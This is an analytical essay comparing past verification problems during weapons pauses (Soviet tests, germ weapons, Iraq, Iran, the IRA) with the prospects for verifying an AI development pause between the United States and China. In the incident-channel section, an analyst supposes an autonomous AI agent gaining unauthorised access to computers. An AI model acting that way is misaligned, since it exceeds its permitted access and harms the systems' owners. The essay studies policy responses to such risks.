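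### Nuclear laboratories without tests, 1958–1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests, which put the US government under great political pressure, according to a history by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. President Eisenhower replied that the United States would stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviets would start talks on inspection, as Time's *The Atom* recounts. Apart from two Soviet tests in early November, neither country tested a bomb for almost three years, although they had signed no agreement. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing after giving notice, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had promised not to test unless the West did first.

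Both sides kept their bombs, test sites and design laboratories. Time describes the moratorium as a frustrating period for the specialists at the two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, who could not know when their country might need them again. Edward Teller, who ran Livermore, reported in July 1959 that the moratorium was still the most important factor in its work. Los Alamos partly got around the moratorium by secretly carrying out 35 experiments between January 1960 and August 1961. In these, a bomb core released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, to check that weapons would not go off by accident. American officials did not count the experiments as weapons tests, but a Soviet analyst who learned of them might well have.

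In conclusions that the U.S. State Department later published, a working group of government scientists predicted that how quickly the laboratories deteriorated would depend on how long a halt lasted and whether their staff thought it was permanent. A government that wants to keep its experts therefore has a reason to tell them that work will soon resume. If its rival hears of this, the reassurance looks like a plan to break out of the halt.

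The group also expected the Soviets to gain something through leaks and espionage, and could not agree whether a halt would help or harm the United States militarily.

Each side had a limited view of the other. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, according to another National Security Archive account. Nobody built the network, and even a complete one would have missed preparations for a test because it could detect only explosions.

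The Americans mainly suspected the Soviets of hiding underground tests. In the summer of 1961 a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that the Soviets could have tested secretly, but that it had no evidence they had. The list of tests that Russia published in 1996 includes none between November 1958 and September 1961. Although the list is Russia's own, nothing since has contradicted it.

Americans worried about secret Soviet tests but did not foresee that the Soviet Union would resume testing openly. The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume, and two days later it began a long series of tests that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. Kennedy, who had already been considering whether to resume American tests, appealed to Khrushchev without success. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric tests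 until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement, partly because Kennedy hesitated and partly because preparations were slow.

In March 1962 Kennedy said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear testing without inspection. He also rejected another halt in which laboratories stayed ready to test, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. If he was right, a pause that lets both sides keep their research teams gives a better hedge to the government that can order its scientists to stay.

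In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests out because they could not agree on inspections. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, attached four conditions to their support:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and hold good scientists
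- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting other countries' tests

Kennedy accepted these safeguards, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. In effect, the United States announced that it would hedge and explained why. None of the three original parties ever tested in the atmosphere again. The safeguards may have helped by making senators and generals less afraid of a second surprise. It is less clear that they reassured Moscow. The Soviets could still develop weapons through underground tests, so they had less to fear from American readiness than they would have had under a complete ban.

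### Germ laboratories after the 1972 convention

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from the University of Maryland research centre CISSM, the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, then destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. The Soviet Union opposed a treaty against such weapons until 1971. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining them.

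The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't ban the underlying science. Parties may keep microbes and toxins in amounts that suit protective or peaceful purposes, so both superpowers kept pathogens, laboratories and specialists for vaccines and defence. Whether a laboratory was legal depended largely on what its owner meant to do with the results, and the convention provided no inspectors to check this.

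The Soviet Union used this gap to build an enormous weapons programme. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its senior managers, later moved to the United States and became Ken Alibek. His book *Biohazard* describes hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox stored near Moscow and other Russian cities. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the work went on at five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, two ministries and a supposedly civilian drug complex called Biopreparat.

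Western governments suspected a Soviet violation but did not learn its full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory, and the United States soon asked whether the laboratory had caused the outbreak. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

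Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately on 15 May 1990. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), Alibek delivered the reply his organisation had helped write, and a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, told him that "none of what is written here is true." Karpov's ministry was supposed to defend the programme abroad. Even if British and American officials had correctly judged Karpov to be honest, they would have learned little about what the laboratories were doing.

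Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. In the late 1960s, the US government covertly spread disinformation implying that it had a secret germ weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their germ weapons programme. Soviet officials also appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

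Mirror imaging may have made the belief easier to hold. Soviet officials who hid their own weapons work behind a drug company would naturally wonder what American drug companies were hiding. Alibek believed for most of his career that the American programme was continuing, but he later wrote that he became convinced it was over when he and other Soviet experts toured former American weapons sites in December 1991.

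How far that belief drove Soviet policy remains uncertain. The managers who later gave accounts lacked clearance for the highest decisions, and the CIA has kept an unknown number of its reports secret. Soviet leaders may have sincerely feared an American programme, used the fear to justify one they already wanted, or both. Fear alone would not easily explain the size of the programme they built. The case suggests that a government should be careful about bluffing before a pause, because its rival may still believe the bluff once the pause begins.

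### Iraq's missing weapons, 1991–2003

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors then discovered that Iraq had come much closer to building a nuclear bomb than Western intelligence services had realised. Iraq also destroyed many weapons that summer without telling inspectors, and it kept poor records. It had largely disarmed as required, but it had violated its duty to disclose and could not later prove that the weapons were gone.

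Iraq kept its weapons scientists and many factories with both civilian and military uses. It also continued to hide things until August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review, concluded that Iraqi leaders then decided they could not keep up large-scale deception and turned to disclosure, according to extracts in *Time*. But because Iraq had a record of cheating until it was caught and then retreating, inspectors and analysts took its new admissions as proof of how much it had been hiding.

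The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a US think tank, concluded that before 2002 American intelligence had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that analysts may have failed to allow for the decay of old stocks and may have assumed that production would keep growing regardless of inspections. Both mistakes are easy to make when analysts know what a country once had but lack recent information.

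In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, with one agency dissenting, that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They also judged that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because Iraq hid them so well, which made their conclusions very hard to refute. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a programme is active and thinks a thorough search would have a 50% chance of finding it. If a search finds nothing, her estimate should fall to 67%, and after a second independent failure it should fall to 50%. If she thinks Iraq hides things so well that each search has only a 5% chance of success, two failures should lower her estimate only to 78%. The reasoning is valid in both cases, but her answer depends almost entirely on how good she thinks the rival is at hiding.

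Rivals could also misread dual-use equipment. Iraq had tried to import thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, and most US intelligence agencies thought they were for uranium centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, correctly thought they were for artillery rockets.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991, and had given up its biological weapons programme by about 1996.

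The group also found that Saddam wanted to recover these capabilities after sanctions ended. An account in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) likewise reports that he expected to rebuild his arsenal once Iraq had more normal relations with other countries. Captured officials indicated that he had kept Iraq's position ambiguous partly to deter Iran. American analysts were therefore wrong about his arsenal, though closer to right about his intentions. A perfect inventory in 2003 would have removed the immediate case for war, but it would not have settled whether Iraq would rearm over the following decade.

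Saddam also misread Washington, thinking the CIA was far better at spying than it was, according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. If he assumed that the CIA already knew he had no weapons, he would have seen less need to prove it and would have taken American accusations as a pretext. In a review published by the National Security Archive, the CIA faulted its analysts for not considering how events looked to "a paranoid dictatorship." Taking that view would have helped only if they had also recognised that Saddam was trying to impress Iran while satisfying the United Nations.

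### Iran's centrifuges and uranium, 2015–2026

Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers let it keep 6,104 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, installed. Most of the others went into storage under international monitoring. Iran could also keep up to 300 kg of uranium compounds enriched to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons. The US government calculated that, under the agreement, Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, would rise from two or three months to at least a year.

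The American and Israeli governments largely agreed on these numbers but drew different conclusions. President Obama's officials thought a year would be long enough to respond, whatever Iran intended. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the deal a historic mistake because Iran would keep its expertise and much of its equipment and could wait for the limits to expire after 10 to 15 years. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's old weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran. Netanyahu presented it as proof that Iran meant to return to that work. European governments replied that the archive showed why they needed the agreement's inspectors.

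The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021. In early 2023 a senior US defence official estimated that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

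Both camps could claim to have been right, because Iran returned to enrichment with the people and machines it had kept, as the critics had feared, but only after the United States had left the deal. Nobody can observe what Iran would have done if the United States had stayed. The centrifuges Iran kept allowed it either to respond to a broken deal or to break out of an intact one, and the two would have looked much the same afterwards.

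American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States later joined in. The day before the attack, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began, but they have still never seen it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

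The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). The agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. By February 2026, the IAEA could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or location, and Iran had told the agency that threats and acts of aggression made normal inspections "legally untenable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

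A country might refuse inspectors because it is building a bomb or because it fears they will help its enemies choose targets. Satellite images cannot establish which explanation is right. They showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, and activity at the enrichment sites of Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA said it could not confirm the purpose of the activity at those two sites without access.

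On 28 February, the day after that report, the United States and Israel attacked again, beginning a longer war. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not settle it, and the memorandum soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter.

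Rivals can suspect a site even when nobody has seen forbidden work there, as with Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Satellite images published in 2026 showed more road traffic around it than ever before but could not show whether it held centrifuges. Iran denies any nuclear work there and has not answered the IAEA's requests for access, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). On 26 November Trump said that he would "absolutely hit" the site if strikes resumed, although "we haven't seen any real activity there," as quoted in Rai's *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (2026). The site seems to be a target more because its tunnels are deep than because of any observed activity.

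The two sides were still trying to arrange talks in early December. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December that Iran was ready to negotiate but that the United States had attacked it three times during earlier talks, according to Amar Ujala (2026). Washington wants Iran to hand over the enriched uranium. Iran's security chief insists that it will stay in the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The uranium is worth more to a government that wants a bomb, but also to one that expects another attack and has little else to bargain with.

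### The IRA's weapons, 1994–2005

The Provisional IRA, an armed group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, declared a ceasefire in 1994, broke it in February 1996 and restored it in July 1997. It kept its weapons throughout. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, had good reason to see the arsenal as preparation for another return to violence. Many republicans saw giving up the weapons as surrender.

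In May 2000 the IRA agreed to let two outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps. They were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a South African politician who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid. In their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000), they wrote that the dumps held a substantial amount of explosives and weapons and that nobody could use them without detection. They went back in October (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa 2000) and again before publishing their third report in May 2001 (Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa 2001), and found no tampering either time.

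The inspectors could establish that the IRA was not drawing on the weapons in the dumps they visited, but not how many other dumps existed. According to Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, the unionist peer Lord Laird asked the government whether the inspectors had made a detailed list and, if not, what the merits of the exercise were. The government stressed in reply that the weapons could not be used undetected. The Irish Times' *Inspections of dumps are not final answer says Trimble* reported that David Trimble, the leading unionist politician, accepted the inspections as an immediate way to build confidence but wanted a timetable for putting the arms permanently beyond use.

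The IRA destroyed some weapons between 2001 and 2003. A deal to destroy the rest collapsed in December 2004 after Ian Paisley, another unionist leader, demanded photographs, according to the Italian news agency AgenSIR. Paisley wanted the photographs as evidence, but to the IRA they would have been pictures of a surrender. His demand for proof therefore made disarmament harder for the IRA to accept, without changing how many guns would be destroyed.

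In July 2005 the IRA ended its armed campaign, and in September an independent commission supervised the destruction of what it believed were all the remaining arms. At their press conference, the members of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (2005) gave three reasons for this belief. The total fell within the range estimated by British and Irish security forces. Those forces had heard that IRA members were searching the country for weapons. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many sizes, as if people had collected it from hiding places over many years.

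The loose ammunition is a good example of an index, because a group that meant to hand over only an impressive sample would have had less reason to collect it. Suppose loose ammunition would turn up 80% of the time if the IRA was giving up everything and 40% if it was keeping a reserve. A commissioner who was 60% confident of full disarmament should then become 75% confident. A unionist who had not seen the ammunition and began at 20% should rise to only 33%, even if he fully believed the report of it.

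General John de Chastelain, the Canadian who chaired the commission, did not claim certainty. The estimates were ranges, some weapons had gone to breakaway groups, and a man who had hidden a cache might have died without telling anyone where it was. He accepted that somebody might one day find IRA weapons in a field, and that anyone with fertiliser and sugar could make new explosives. Disarmament therefore did not prevent a return to violence. Its value as a signal came more from how politically hard it was for the leadership to persuade its own members to do something many of them found humiliating.

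Within months, the Independent Monitoring Commission (2006), a separate body that reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, had heard that the IRA had not handed over all its weapons. It called the reports credible, according to Moriarty and Keenan's *De Chastelain disagrees with IMC on republican weapons*. The disarmament commissioners, Nieminen, de Chastelain and Sens, asked the IRA's representative, who told them that the leadership had questioned each of its commanders and that all had confirmed giving up the weapons under their control. In *Independent commission on decommissioning its report in full*, the commissioners therefore stood by their conclusion. According to Magill's opinion article *IMC misleads on IRA decommissioning*, Irish police intelligence did not confirm the new reports either.

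A few months later the monitors offered an explanation that could reconcile the two accounts. They wrote that any weapons kept "would have been withheld under local control despite the instructions of the leadership," a passage that Northern Ireland Secretary Peter Hain read out in answer to the MP Philip Dunne (2006). If local commanders had kept weapons against orders, those weapons were little evidence of whether the leadership planned to fight again.

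Ten years later, the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) and MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, reached a similar view. In a published assessment (PSNI 2015), they judged that paramilitary groups had decommissioned most but not all of their weapons, and that individual members had since obtained small numbers of guns. They also judged that the leaders of the main groups were committed to peaceful means. The commission had probably been wrong about the last few weapons but right that the war was over, two questions that its critics in 2005 had tended to treat as one.

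### Sorting the judgements

Several cases contain more than one error, sometimes in opposite directions, so it makes more sense to classify the judgements than the cases.

| Judgement | What later evidence indicates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some US officials suspected secret Soviet nuclear tests, 1958–61 | No sign of any | Probable false alarm |
| The United States did not foresee the open Soviet resumption in 1961 | The Soviets had prepared a long test series | Missed breakout, though no treaty forbade it |
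| Western governments underestimated Soviet germ weapons after 1972 | A vast illegal programme | Missed violation |
| Soviet officials believed that the United States still made germ weapons | The US had ended its programme | False alarm |
| The United States and Britain believed that Iraq had banned weapons in 2003 | No stockpiles or active nuclear programme | False alarm |
| Parties to the 2015 deal relied on Iran's longer breakout time, 2016–18 | Iran kept to the main limits | Managed uncertainty |
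| Governments have tried to interpret Iran's missing uranium since June 2025 | Inspectors have had no access | Unresolved |
| Governments accepted the IRA's disarmament in 2005 | Some arms probably remained, but the campaign did not resume | Managed uncertainty |

Managed uncertainty means that observers never learned everything the other side had, but had enough information and time to act sensibly. In the Iranian deal, inspectors could count the enriched uranium and the declared centrifuges, and Iran would have needed about a year to break out with them. In Northern Ireland, the governments could tolerate a few hidden rifles because so few could not decide the conflict.

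Inspections alone did not reassure rivals. Inspectors were in Iraq for the four months before the 2003 invasion, but their failure to find weapons did not persuade Washington that Iraq had none. In Iran, inspectors kept visiting until the day of the first attack. Observers' past mistakes also influenced their later judgements. American analysts had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, which made them readier to believe in 2002 that Iraq was hiding one.

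### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The table's eight cases include three false alarms and two misses, but they can't show how often governments misread pauses, because historians tend to write about pauses that ended in surprise, scandal or war. Suppose there had been 100 pauses and governments had misread 10 of them. If historians studied eight of those 10 but only four of the 90 that governments read correctly, the error rate among the pauses they studied would be 67% instead of 10%.

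Selection could also hide errors. If the Soviet Union had survived and nobody had defected, its germ weapons might still be only a disputed suspicion. An undiscovered violation would appear in the records as compliance. The known cases may therefore include a higher share of errors than ordinary pauses do, yet still leave out some of the worst errors.

Errors are hard to count even within one case. The American view of Iraq could count as one error, three errors about three kinds of weapon, or a new error in every intelligence report for a decade. These judgements also depended on one another, because the same agencies often made them from the same sources. Even five independent pauses chosen at random would reveal little about the error rate. If governments had misread two of the five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

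The cases are better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how common they would be in an AI pause, especially since AI differs greatly from the earlier technologies. Each of these mistakes has happened at least once: a rival believed an old bluff, a country destroyed its weapons without keeping proof, and analysts treated a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

A nuclear test shakes the ground or leaves debris in the air, while a training run inside a busy data centre may produce no comparable sign. Kennedy also had time to recover from the Soviet tests of 1961, because the United States already had a large arsenal and the tests did not give Moscow dominance. An AI breakout could be harder to recover from if it brought a lasting advantage.

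Germ weapons resemble AI in that both use the same equipment as peaceful research. But the Soviet germ weapons programme cost the state money and brought it little visible power, because it could not admit to having the weapons. AI systems earn money and help with other research, so their owner has ordinary reasons to keep everything that would be useful in a breakout. Keeping those systems would therefore be weaker evidence of bad intent than keeping a hidden tank of anthrax.

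Iraq had lost a war, and the limits applied only to Iraq. The United States could invade Iraq at an acceptable risk to itself and then search wherever it liked. The United States and China could not do that to each other, so each would be left with doubts that an invasion and search could have resolved. Both would also be keeping capabilities, and each government would know from its own plans how harmless or dangerous those capabilities could be.

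Iran's case differs from an AI pause partly because Iran accepted limits that its main negotiating partners did not share, but the physical difference matters more. Model weights are harder to account for than uranium, which the IAEA could weigh, because they are easy to copy. Chips are closer to centrifuges because inspectors can count them and put them into storage, but chips could also do commercial work during a pause, such as serving bank customers.

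The IRA's guns aged during the ceasefire, and each one it lost weakened it slightly, whereas a party to an AI pause could lose nearly all its copies of a model and remain as capable as before. The governments in Northern Ireland could also ignore a disobedient local commander with a few rifles, but a laboratory director who kept one forbidden model against orders might have everything needed to run it except the chips. A rival who found out would have trouble believing that the government had not known.

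## How have the United States, China and the AI companies read one another's restraint so far?

The United States and China have talked about AI risk since 2023, and in 2026 several American companies stopped parts of their own work. These events show how rivals react when a government or company proposes or practises restraint while keeping its chips, models and staff, though none of them was a negotiated pause.

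### Geneva and the suspicion of a trap

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, President Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel, and officials from both countries met in Geneva the next year to work on it. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the discussion to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

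Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gave the newspaper two explanations. He said Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also said Chinese officials expected less from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), so losing control of it seemed a remote danger to them.

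If Chinese officials merely doubted the danger, better evidence should make them more willing to talk, but it might not help if they feared a trap, because the Americans could be exploiting a real danger. The Chinese delegates may also simply have wanted relief from export controls and used the meeting to ask for it.

Later events fit the second explanation somewhat better. In November 2024 both governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, so Beijing did not reject every limit, but the agreement required neither side to give up chips or models. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which could break into computer systems with unprecedented skill, alarmed both governments. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that this alarm had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. Beijing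 had no new reason to trust American motives, but it could see the danger more clearly. An emergency channel would still require much less of China than a limit on development.

American observers have their own doubts about China's stated focus on using AI in factories, robots and other applications. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that Americans in the field believe so strongly in AGI that they struggle to accept that China is not pursuing it, and wonder whether the talk of applications hides a secret programme in the mountains. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice. He points out that the heads of leading Chinese laboratories have complained openly about the shortage, and that some have said they may never catch up.

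If China did agree to a pause, Sheehan's puzzle and Remler's doubts would remain, because American analysts couldn't tell from the agreement alone why China had signed. A country with little interest in AGI would give up almost nothing by pausing. A country that wanted AGI badly but lacked the chips would also give up little, and might hope to use the time to get more chips.

### An incident channel without agreed incidents

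On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls, the subject the Chinese delegation had raised in Geneva.

China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. The officials who discussed runaway AI also negotiate tariffs, so each side had some reason to suspect that the other would trade safety for commercial concessions.

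During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two countries agreed on a dialogue and a communication channel. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and hold the next round in November. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.

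Analysts told VOA which AI incidents might lead the United States and China to notify each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks.

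Sisson's distinction would matter a lot in a pause. A government that reported an accident during a large training run would also be admitting to the run. An honest government might therefore come under suspicion for using the channel, while a violator could look safe by staying silent. Negotiators could reduce this problem by promising leniency for self-reported accidents, although a violator might then report a small accident to gain credit. Triolo also thought that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

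On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command. He warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out three days later.

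At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor their understanding on human control of military decisions.

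It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but no public account of it seems to have appeared by 4 December. The officials may have met without announcing it, postponed the meeting or moved the subject into preparations for the December summit in Miami. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because they would have reason to keep quiet about both a useful confidential exchange and a cancellation.

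### Export controls and who would gain from a pause

American officials usually present the country's lead in AI as protection. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to TechRadar. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies found almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

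If they are right about the race, a pause gives the follower time to catch up. The White House has accused Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. A laboratory that had stopped training could still lose its methods this way. According to the Los Angeles Times, many in Washington also believe that China negotiated as the weaker party over its entry into the World Trade Organization and over cybersecurity, and won terms that later hurt American companies.

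Chinese observers can see the same pause as a way to make the American lead permanent. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, called the summit the friendliest meeting between the two presidents that year but said it would not alter "the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

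Both fears can be reasonable, because which country gains from a pause depends on how fast each one's chip stock grows while training stops. Suppose the United States starts a two-year pause with five times as many chips as China and doubles its stock every year. If export controls hold China's growth to 50% a year, the United States ends the pause with almost nine times as many chips. If China instead triples its stock every year, the ratio falls to about 2.2. Negotiators who leave export controls out of the talks would therefore still influence which side gains from the pause.

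American policy has given mixed evidence of whether Washington is trying to hold China back. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, a congressional committee revealed. Some approvals were for firms on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Alibaba and ByteDance had also commented on the proposed conditions of sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), which adds to concerns that Washington has been too accommodating. Yet a Chinese official looking at the new controls in November could conclude that Washington was trying to hold China back.

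Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Ordering fewer chips than allowed is a kind of restraint, but Bessent interpreted it as a bid for independence. He may be right, since a domestic supply would protect China if the United States stopped selling. It would also give China a hedge that it could keep expanding during a pause.

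On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood this, although Washington would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also reported two meetings in November at which military officials discussed crisis communication and unsafe encounters. Colby could have said this whatever the United States intended. The regular meetings are slightly better evidence, because they take effort and give each side some practice in asking what the other is doing.

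Colby and Sullivan disagree about what Chinese officials believe. Sullivan thinks those officials suspect a trap, while Colby thinks they know that nobody is strangling them. Each was describing how China saw policies he had helped make.

### Anthropic's pause proposal, seen from Shanghai

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It said one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less, so well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

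Less than two weeks after Anthropic called for a pause, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a detailed response. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats the proposal largely as positioning. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days before making the proposal, and investors had just valued it at $965 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months. On 9 June, five days after the proposal, the company released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

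The releases are weak evidence about whether Anthropic sincerely wanted a collective pause. Anthropic had said that stopping alone would achieve little, so a company that sincerely wanted a pause would probably have kept releasing models until others agreed, as would one that only wanted publicity. The timing of the share sale is a little more informative, because a company looking for investors has an extra reason to advertise both its caution and its technical lead. But Anthropic had argued for caution before it planned to sell shares, so the timing doesn't rule out sincerity.

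The Fudan researchers' argument about national security is harder to answer. Anthropic refuses to let its models carry out mass surveillance of Americans or control fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers object that these limits mainly protect people in the United States. They cite press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, was using Mythos and that Anthropic had sent six engineers to help it, including with offensive cyber operations. A pause on training would leave all of this in place. Chinese officials might believe that Amodei sincerely wanted a pause and still worry about the NSA, because he does not decide what the American government does with the models it already has.

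The researchers warn that a pause proposal could become "a rhetorical tool in state competition" and say that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, which, if true, would apply to China as well. Their analysis comes from a university and does not show what the Chinese leadership privately thinks.

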